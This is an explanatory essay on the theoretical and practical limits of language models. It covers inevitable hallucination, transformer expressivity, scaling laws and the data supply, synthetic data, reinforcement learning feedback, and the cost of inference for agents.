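A sensible bias fails mostly on rules that have no pattern. With ten binary digits as input there are 2^1,024 possible yes-or-no rules, and a simple count shows that most of them have no description much shorter than a full list of the 1,024 answers. The world seems far more regular than most of these rules. Legg and Hutter's formula reflects the same expectation by giving extra weight to simple environments.

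Neural networks seem to share this preference for simplicity. In a 2024 paper on the theorem, Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that language models favour simple sequences even when their weights are random, and that networks designed for images could pick out regularities in unrelated kinds of data. The theorem is no special obstacle to machines, because people too can learn from a few examples only where their assumptions fit. These findings don't show, however, that a transformer's biases are good enough for everything people do.

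### Errors that no model can avoid

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli define a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one, and prove that every model must hallucinate on some questions.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a version of the proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number answers. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. Errors are "unavoidable" only in the sense that, for any list of models, somebody can construct a set of correct answers that each model gets wrong at least once. The proof gives no error rate,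 and it does not show that a model must be wrong about medicine or history, where the truth does not depend on what the model answers.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their proof has a small mistake. They choose the model that will fail question *k* by taking the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so their method still makes each model fail only once. The claim is correct, and using a list in which every model appears infinitely often would repair the proof.

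A stronger version of the argument uses a question whose correct answers were not chosen to make the model fail. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a language model always answered this question with yes or no and was wrong only a finite number of times, adding a list of corrections would produce a program that was always right, which Turing showed to be impossible. The model must therefore be wrong infinitely often. The same kind of argument shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it is safe.

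This proof depends on requiring the model to answer yes or no. A model with a computer could instead run the program for an hour, then answer "yes" if it stopped and "I don't know" if it didn't. It would leave some questions open but never give a false answer. No human programmer has a method that settles every case either.

Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), deal with errors that matter more in practice. They study base models, which have been through pre-training only, and assume the models are well calibrated, so that statements given a 70 per cent probability are true about 70 per cent of the time. One result is that a base model's rate of false statements when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate when it judges whether statements are valid, in a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid statements.

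Another result concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The reasoning uses an estimation method that Turing helped to develop. When many facts appear only once in a sample, many others of the same kind are probably missing from it, and the model can only guess those.

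"Unavoidable" in this case means unavoidable for a calibrated base model that answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of questions and a calculator could answer what it covers, say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. They blame part of the problem on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, so that a guess can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75 per cent confident, and deducting three points for each error. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

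*p* − 3(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75.

A system that abstains from most questions is not very versatile. Looking things up reduces usefulness less than abstaining does. Mohsin and colleagues prove that a model of finite size cannot store unlimited unrelated facts, but an agent with a search engine doesn't have to store them.

Roger Penrose has drawn a broader conclusion from a related theorem. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that mathematicians can still see that the statement is true, so their thinking cannot be the work of any ordinary computer. The usual reply is that mathematicians can be certain of the statement only if they know the rules are consistent, and people have no guarantee that the rules behind their own reasoning never lead to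 a contradiction. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose does not rule out some other kind of computation in the brain. If Penrose were right, the obstacle would apply to every digital computer, not just to language models.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Other arguments concern the transformer itself. When someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups many times, an observer can find the ball by following it through each swap, so more swaps take more steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all the tokens in parallel within each layer, so one pass through the model takes the same number of successive steps for ten swaps as for ten thousand.

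William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in 2023 by proving that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems with a reasonable number of simple components that count how many of their inputs are on. Tracking the ball through a list of any length almost certainly lies outside this class, but nobody has proved it, just as nobody has proved that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly.

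The limit concerns lists of all lengths taken together, and it may hardly matter for short ones. A model could work out the combined effect of each pair of swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. A model may or may not learn this shortcut in training.

Writing out intermediate steps removes most of the restriction. After each swap, the model writes down where the ball is. The next pass needs only that note and the next swap, which is easy. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 how the gain depends on the number of written steps, using a slightly modified transformer for the main results:

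- If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve every problem that needs a fixed amount of memory, including the cups.
- If it grows as a fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

A language model that reasons in writing can use as many passes as it needs. It can propose a route, follow it to a dead end, record the failure and try another. A common argument holds that language models cannot plan because they spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, but that limit applies only to a single pass. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games included lists of planned moves.

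LeCun has made a different objection, that small errors accumulate. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no error (0.999^1,000). This assumes that the model never notices a mistake. With an independent one-in-a-million chance of error in each of its 17 million lines, the Riemann proof would have had about one chance in 24 million of being right. Lean flags faulty steps, so a model can correct them as it goes. LeCun's objection is stronger for work without such a checker.

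Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the written steps will be few enough to be practical.

Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots" suggests an even tighter restriction. Guerzhoy takes it as an analogy with n-gram models, older programs that predict a word from a fixed number of preceding ones. An n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits it needs may be too far back. The analogy fails for addition because large language models can attend to every token in the context window and write out the sum column by column.

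### Recent claims of a limit at any scale

Several recent papers, all posted as preprints without peer review, make broader claims than these theorems support. Besides their theorems on false answers, Mohsin and colleagues describe limits on reasoning, long contexts, retrieval and the use of images. They claim that models complete patterns instead of drawing inferences, because training rewards likely tokens rather than valid logic, and that models break down on unfamiliar problems.

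That describes pre-training, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does reward correct answers. Systems in 2026 have passed this limit in some cases, as Astra did on new games and Claude did in a proof that Lean's kernel accepted. Some of the paper's other limits are not really limits of principle. For example, the paper attributes poor use of long contexts partly to a lack of training on distant positions in a text, and suggests a training schedule to correct this.

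*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, November 2026) argues that a language model fails at any task that requires going outside the "convex hull" of its training data, causal reasoning that the data doesn't encode, or information from after training ended. The convex hull is the region one can reach by blending examples in any proportions.

They tested this with a short circuit whose voltage is limited by diodes. A model wrote scripts to generate measurements, once from basic facts about the circuit and once from the full experimental procedure, and the team compared the results with a real experiment. In real data, voltage, current and resistance never agree exactly, because each measurement has its own noise. The typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms in the experiment and 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, about what rounding error would leave. The data generated from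 the full procedure also had every reading below 0.3 volts, which is the wrong operating range for the circuit.

This is good evidence against accepting a model's invented data as measurements, but poor evidence of a limit on discovery, because a physicist who made up readings without touching the circuit would also get the noise wrong. The geometric condition is also too broad. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and LeCun argued in 2021 that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost always lie outside the convex hull of the old ones, so any image classifier that works already operates outside the hull. The Riemann proof, which appeared in the same month as the paper, also counts against the proposed limit. Either the proof lay within the horizon, in which case the horizon does not prevent major discoveries, or it lay outside, in which case a language model has crossed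 the horizon.

Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, makes the boldest claim, that neural networks cannot produce AGI "regardless of scale". The argument is conceptual and draws partly on John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. But the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the example does not show a limit on what a machine can do. Bui also objects that neural networks are static and cannot reorganise themselves. That fairly describes most deployed models, but test-time training and Google's Hope design already change some weights during use.

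In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) claims that general intelligence has to satisfy 23 constraints at different levels of description, such as computation, evolution, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's symbols connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. Bakshi argues that no level reduces to another, and therefore that no single advance, and no amount of scaling alone, can produce AGI.

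The conclusion does not follow from the premise. Economists cannot restate inflation in the terms of physics, yet economies consist entirely of physical things, and whatever produces the physical events also produces the inflation. Similarly, one training process could produce abilities that need separate explanations. The paper does make five predictions that evidence could refute, and it acknowledges that architectures already in development may resolve some of the constraints.

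*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines generality relative to a chosen collection of tasks and how often each one comes up. It argues that an arbitrarily small change in those frequencies can stop a system from counting as general. However, if only 1 per cent of the tasks change, the system's average success rate can change by at most one percentage point. A tiny change therefore matters only if the system was already close to the pass mark, or if the definition allows no failures of some kind. The paper is right that a predicted date for AGI means little until somebody specifies the tasks, but this does not limit what people can build.

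Guerzhoy sorted the best-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they imply, and a surprising number concern learnability. LeCun's case for world models is an example. A large enough neural network can represent a model of the physical world, but whether it can learn one from a feasible amount of text is an open question. No existing theorem settles this, so the evidence has to come from measuring how much models learn from the data they get.

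## How much data does each improvement take, and is there enough of it?

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind made the best-known measurement of how much language models learn from text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results:

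loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

The loss is the average of the penalty −ln *p* over many tokens, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. The second term is the extra loss from having limited weights, and the third, the data term, is the extra loss from training on limited text. The fitted values of *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are those that best match the training runs.

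The exponent *b* determines how much text each improvement takes. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/*b*) times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues reported *b* as 0.28, which makes the multiple 11.9.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that this fit was faulty. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, then fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its users later confirmed, and rounding *b* down from 0.2849 had worsened the match further. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the same formula to a different collection of web text, assuming that *a* and *b* are equal.

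| Fit | *b* | Data needed to halve the data term | Starting from 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.285 | 11.4 times | 16 trillion |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 7.1 times | 10 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 6.7 times | 9.3 trillion |

The table starts from the 1.4 trillion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The corrected fit predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, of which 1.82 is unavoidable, 0.08 comes from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. Adding nearly 8 trillion tokens would roughly halve the part from limited data, lowering the total loss by only about 0.04, or 2 per cent.

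A developer would normally enlarge the model as well. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to use more computation is to increase weights and tokens at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each weight. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so halving both avoidable terms takes about 49 times as much computation under the corrected fit.

### How far to trust the formula

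The advice on balancing weights and tokens has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) retested it and attributes the nearly constant ratio to *a* and *b* being almost equal. Forecasts of the loss at much larger scales are less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for versions of the formula that matched each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the one the usual procedure returned. They extended these versions to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, and the resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arose because the usual procedure had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, the estimates from two versions that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor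 of 75.

The formula can also overestimate the gains from more data. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that models trained on a very large number of tokens for their size kept improving, but more slowly than the scaling law predicted.

If *b* depended on the design of the model, a better design might make each improvement take much less data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) argues that it depends on the text. A model has to use earlier words to predict the next one, and distant words have a weaker influence than close ones, so it takes more examples to detect. The paper estimates that a model needs about *n*^(2β) tokens of data to make use of words *n* places back, where β describes how fast the influence weakens. Using that much context brings the loss to within about *n*^(−γ) of its minimum, where γ is another measurable property of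 the text. Putting the two together gives

*b* = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so *b* should be about 0.18, which is consistent with the learning curves of trained models. At that rate, halving the avoidable loss takes about 43 times the data. The result applies only to models that learn quickly enough to use the context within their reach. If it also holds for larger and more varied text collections, better designs could reduce the data needed by a constant factor, but they would not change the multiple of data needed for each further halving.

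### How a small fall in loss can bring a large gain

A 2 per cent fall in loss, which takes nearly seven times the data, can still make a model much better at some tasks, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy to predict or don't matter much. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the decisive step in a calculation, and further training raises the probability the model gives the correct token from 10 to 90 per cent. The model now usually gets the calculation right, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0022.

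*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the losses of individual tokens during training and found that they often drop in sudden steps. The average loss falls smoothly because these steps happen at different times. A model can therefore acquire a new ability without a sudden drop in its average loss.

Small gains also matter in long tasks, where errors accumulate. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 97 to 99 per cent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 5 to 37 per cent. The average loss on those steps needs to fall by only about 0.02 to achieve this.

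The same arithmetic makes the loss a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. The loss could also fall by 0.0022 because the model got slightly better at predicting punctuation, which would have little practical value.

### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated for Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of text good enough for training. If training sets kept growing as they had been, the largest would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The median estimate is 2028, by which time the stock would have grown to about 400 trillion tokens. It would happen sooner if developers trained models on far more tokens than the 20-to-1 ratio suggests, as many do to get small models that are cheap to run.

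The first version of the study, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The later version is more optimistic because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be good training material and models could usefully be trained on the same text several times.

The largest training sets that developers disclosed in 2025 were well below the limit. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, including images and video. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish these figures for their leading models.

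A set of 40 trillion tokens can grow 7.5-fold before it reaches the public stock of 300 trillion. That is enough to halve the data term once more under the corrected scaling law, but not under the original fit. Adding public text can therefore bring only a limited further gain, although one more halving could still matter a great deal for ability.

Some developers apparently faced a shortage earlier. In August 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* cited a report that OpenAI was running out of high-quality web data, and that changes to pre-training that helped small models had failed to help large ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said the world has reached "peak data", and Elon Musk has said AI has exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes these claims. The claims are compatible with Epoch's estimate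 if they refer to the best text, because books, research papers and well-written code make up a small part of the 300 trillion tokens. The estimate excludes private messages and company documents, which developers would need permission to use.

### Why do children need so much less?

A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on as much text as a person might encounter. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so Qwen3's training set is equivalent to about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times what the child hears.

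Small models have learned a surprising amount from about as many words as a child hears. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the winning entries scored higher on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. However, those tests mainly covered grammar and basic language understanding, and the winners had been trained on the same text many more times than a child could hear it. In 2025, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. In the 2024 competition, a model that combined next-token prediction with filling in missing words did best, and entries that used more computation generally scored higher. None of these models comes close to a 13-year-old in conversation or common sense.

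The ratio of 270,000 makes the model look somewhat less efficient than it is, because Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, as well as law, medicine and programming, and no child learns all that from 100 million words. A fair comparison would count only the data the model needs to match what the child can do, but nobody knows how much that is.

It also leaves out what children see, touch and try. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) contrast large models, which need vast amounts of text, with infants, who learn language from limited data with the help of several senses, a body and other people. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about 115 trillion bytes of visual data, compared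 with about 144 trillion bytes for Qwen3's text at four bytes a token. By this measure, the child does not have much less data than the model.

But one second of vision is much like the next, so most of those bytes add little. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, which would be hard to explain if the missing data came mainly through the eyes. Pictures haven't helped much in BabyLM either, where no entry in the 2024 track for text and images beat the organisers' baseline models. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, though. In a 2024 experiment, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Given one of 22 common words and four pictures, the model chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

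Fellous and colleagues go further and propose that a body is necessary for general intelligence. One of their reasons is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But every agreed example is also an animal, so this doesn't show which of their shared features is essential.

Evolution is another possible source of the missing data. Over hundreds of millions of years it shaped a brain that is ready to learn, and some researchers compare pre-training to evolution rather than childhood. But the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits. That is some 750 megabytes, far too little to store the content of a library, so evolution must have supplied mainly a good way of learning, through useful inductive biases. Human brains are evidence that such a method exists and can greatly reduce the data needed. They don't show how to build it, or that a machine must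 have it to reach the same abilities.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion weights. They found that up to four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit faded. In their formula, a text of *U* tokens that the model reads once and then repeats *R* times is worth about

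*U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4))]

tokens of new text. Four passes (*R* = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original, 40 passes about 15 times and any number of passes at most 16.4 times. This does not multiply Epoch's 300 trillion tokens, because Villalobos and colleagues had already included the value of repetition in that figure.

Computing power has grown much faster than the supply of text, so Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked in 2025 how best to use unlimited computation on a fixed amount of data. Making a model larger and training it more times on the same text eventually leads it to memorise details of that text and get worse at predicting other text. They countered this with weight decay, which continually pulls the model's weights towards zero, and found that the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models from different random starting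 points and averaged their predictions, which cancelled out some of the models' individual errors.

They estimated that all these methods together could make 200 million tokens as useful as about five times as many. A single model an eighth of the group's size could then learn to imitate the group, keeping 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging. A fivefold saving would be almost enough to halve the data term again, but the largest disclosed training set is 200,000 times the size of the one used here. The team predicts that the saving will persist with more data, though nobody has shown this near the scale of a leading model.

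### Text written by machines

Developers can also have a model write new training text, often by rewording existing documents. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, compared this with repeating the original text. A model answered 23.8 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes through the original, and 28.9 per cent after one pass through ten different rewordings. Varied wording apparently helps a model learn a fact and not just a particular sentence. However, rewording cannot supply facts missing from the original, and it may introduce errors.

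Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model learns from text written by the previous one, quality declines until the output becomes repetitive and strange. They called this model collapse. Rare words and facts disappear first. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a model's output, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A new model trained only on that sample will never use the word, and neither will any of its successors. Mistakes also build up over the generations.

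In that experiment, new text replaced most or all of the old. In another 2024 study, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined what happens when developers keep the real text and add each generation's output to it. In a simple mathematical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so that after ten it is ten times as large. With accumulation, the error after *n* generations is at most

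1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the original, which never exceeds 1.64 however long the process goes on. They found the same contrast when they trained language models on children's stories, and with models that generate images and molecules.

Developers keep their real data, so collapse is less of a threat to AI than some headlines suggested, but a model can avoid collapse without improving. In a 2024 theoretical study, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1 per cent of poor synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from a larger training set. Much depends on how the synthetic data is filtered. In mathematics, a developer can generate millions of solutions and train only on those that a checker accepts, which adds real information about what works. For history essays, the filter may be another model with the same misconceptions.

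### How little a pass or fail reveals

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes use of such a checker directly and needs no human text beyond the problems themselves. But a pass or a fail contains very little information. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the result of an attempt conveys on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when success and failure are equally likely. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, it is only 0.011 bits, so all 1,000 attempts together yield about 11 bits.

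In pre-training, by contrast, every token provides a correction. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, each token conveys about 2.8 bits, so a text of 50,000 tokens conveys about 140,000 bits. A long attempt at a programming problem can also run to 50,000 tokens, but the model receives at most one bit at the end, with no indication of which tokens led to the result. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the bits in a text concern unpredictable details that are no use to the model, whereas the result of an attempt directly concerns the skill being trained.

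A few bits can be enough if the model already has the ability and only needs to learn when to use it. Choosing the best of 1,000 known methods takes about 10 bits. In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small mathematics model on a single problem, and its score on a standard test of 500 other problems rose from 36 to 74 per cent. One problem cannot have taught it that much mathematics. Part of the gain came from presenting answers in the expected form, and the rest presumably came from making better use of what it had learned in pre-training. The low yield is therefore a bigger obstacle for skills that a model has to learn from scratch.

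A model can learn more from each attempt if developers mark individual steps or return error messages, but someone still has to build the tasks. A task environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, with assignments and software that marks the results. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. That autumn Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, was paying them a total of more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour.

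At that rate, a task that takes a specialist ten hours to write and check costs $850. A thousand such tasks cost less than $1 million, which a large laboratory can easily afford. But experts could not replace the web as a source of text, because at 1,000 words an hour, a trillion tokens would cost about $64 billion. Developers therefore use people mainly to set problems, write marking schemes and judge results, and rely on the model to produce most of the text. Costs are highest in fields where a person has to judge every attempt, because they rise with each round of training.

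### What OpenAI's figures show about pre-training

By 2025 many commentators thought pre-training had stopped producing large gains. OpenAI published unusual evidence on this in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's base models predict a fixed body of text they had not trained on. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

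GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

The decline was far from steady. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better than either. The big falls began with GPT-5.3 in 2026. People who said in 2025 that pre-training had slowed were therefore right about OpenAI's main models at the time, although the slowdown did not last.

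The slowdown was partly a choice. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stages after pre-training, because new methods there could produce a better model with less computation. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to AI doing some of the research. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

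There are reasons to be cautious about the series. The test text is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so the series is a better measure of progress in predicting software than in predicting language generally. The sample is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

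A change in how the software splits text into tokens may also have distorted the comparison between older and newer models. If a new method splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, the total loss is spread over fewer tokens, and a score of 0.91 becomes 0.96 even though the model predicts the code no worse. OpenAI switched methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures allow for this. If they don't, the models may have improved somewhat during the flat period. The later falls would be unaffected if the method stayed the same. Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's method, reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base on the same test, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's head of AI acknowledged that scores from laboratories that split text differently are not directly comparable.

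Nobody knows the lowest possible score on this code, either. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37 per cent of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible score is 0.5, and 71 per cent if it is 0.7. Pachocki expects progress in perplexity to look slower as models approach the limit, with each small fall bringing a larger gain in ability. He also expects new "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not claim to know what they will be.

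Mowshowitz notes that the link between the score and the mathematics is only a correlation, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. Perplexity also does not capture the gains from reasoning in writing, because they do not lower it. Nor does good prediction guarantee truth, an objection that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind.

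The figures are evidence against the idea that pre-training had reached its limit by 2025. We can infer much less from them about the shortage of text, because OpenAI did not disclose how much data or computation each model used. If the recent falls came from larger training sets, OpenAI is using up the remaining text faster. If they came from methods that let a model learn more from each token, as Kim and colleagues achieved on a small scale, the text will last longer than the 2022 scaling law implies.

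## What does it cost to read the input and write the output?

A developer pays to collect training data once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model, and long jobs cost far more than short ones. A system that could do any office job but cost ten times a worker's salary would count as AGI under most definitions, yet few employers would want it.

### Where the work arises

When a transformer reads an input, each layer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying a token's query by an earlier token's key gives a score for how relevant the earlier token is. The layer then adds up the values of the earlier tokens, giving more weight to those with high scores. It compares each token with itself and with every token before it, so an input of *n* tokens takes

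*n*(*n* + 1)/2

comparisons. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000, a hundredfold increase for ten times the text.

The rest of the computation, in which the model multiplies each token's numbers by its weights, grows only in proportion to the input's length. For short inputs, it makes up most of the total. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and 80 layers, and each layer has 64 "heads" that make separate comparisons using lists of 128 numbers. Attention takes more computation than everything else only when the input exceeds about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. At a million tokens, attention takes about nine times as much computation as the rest.

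Writing is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and for every new token the chips must fetch the weights from memory again. At two bytes per weight, that is 140 gigabytes (GB) for a fairly small amount of arithmetic, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the waiting, but the chips still have to store all the weights.

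The chips also need the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Working them out again for each new token would be wasteful, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. In many models, several heads share the same keys and values. If the 64 heads in the example share eight sets, a context of 131,072 tokens takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 131,072 bytes, or about 43 GB. Without sharing, it would take 344 GB.

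This storage limits how many people a machine can serve. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 GB of memory. After loading the weights, it has room for only 11 conversations of that length, or more than 1,100 that are a hundredth as long. At each step, the server can read the weights once for all the conversations, but it has to read each conversation's cache separately. With 11 long conversations, the caches make up 77 per cent of the data it reads.

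Memory has therefore become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63 per cent of component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Writing output is slower than reading input, which helps explain why developers charge more for it. Willison (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

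Customers usually pay the output rate for the model's reasoning as well, even if they never see it. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), which tested language models as search tools, found that reasoning tokens made up 28 to 81 per cent of the cost of running the reasoning models. Much of this spending was unnecessary. The paper compared six models with and without reasoning, and four of them found documents at least as well without it, while generating 54 to 96 per cent fewer tokens. Search is easier than research mathematics, though, where long reasoning clearly helps.

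### An agent's bill

An agent calls the model again after each action, and in a simple harness each call includes the whole history so far. Suppose a job takes 100 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens of instructions, results and notes. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 200,000 on the last. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens,

which costs $101 at $10 a million. If the model could read each token only once, the input would cost $2.

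Prompt caching recovers most of the difference. The provider saves the key-value cache between calls, so the model only has to process the new tokens. Providers typically discount the saved part by 90 per cent, which reduces the bill to about $12. The answers don't get worse, because the model uses the same keys and values as before. But the saved text has to match exactly from the beginning, so a harness that edits an early line loses the discount on everything after it. Providers also delete saved caches, often within minutes, to free memory.

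Compaction shortens the history by summarising it. If the harness replaces the history with a 2,000-token summary after every 20 turns, the bill comes to about $25 without caching, including the cost of writing the summaries, and about $5 with caching.

| Method | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read the whole history | $101 | $402 |
| Re-read it with caching | $12 | $44 |
| Summarise every 20 turns | $25 | $50 |
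| Summarise and cache | $5 | $10 |
| Read each token once | $2 | $4 |

Doubling the length of a job roughly quadruples its cost without summaries, even with caching, but only doubles it with summaries. For very long jobs, summaries therefore save more than caching does. But summaries lose information. Patel, for example, complained that Claude Code undid improvements after compaction, and a mistake like that can cost more to fix than the summary saved.

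*CFAgentBench* (2026) measured how much agents read and write in a test of construction-finance work. Forty tasks, each attempted five times, used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, so about 97 per cent were input. At the list prices of Claude Opus 4.8, the whole test would cost about $57 without caching, or 29 cents an attempt. The whole test cost between $0.78 and $2.98 with models whose weights anyone can download. Short office tasks are therefore already cheap, and high bills are mainly a problem for long tasks.

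### What the ARC-AGI-3 runs cost

ARC Prize published the cost of every run when it tested Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. The headline run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000. The one on the Provider Adapter scored much higher and cost about $19,000.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | $40,705 | $18,817 |
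| Medium | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | $49,791 | $23,457 |

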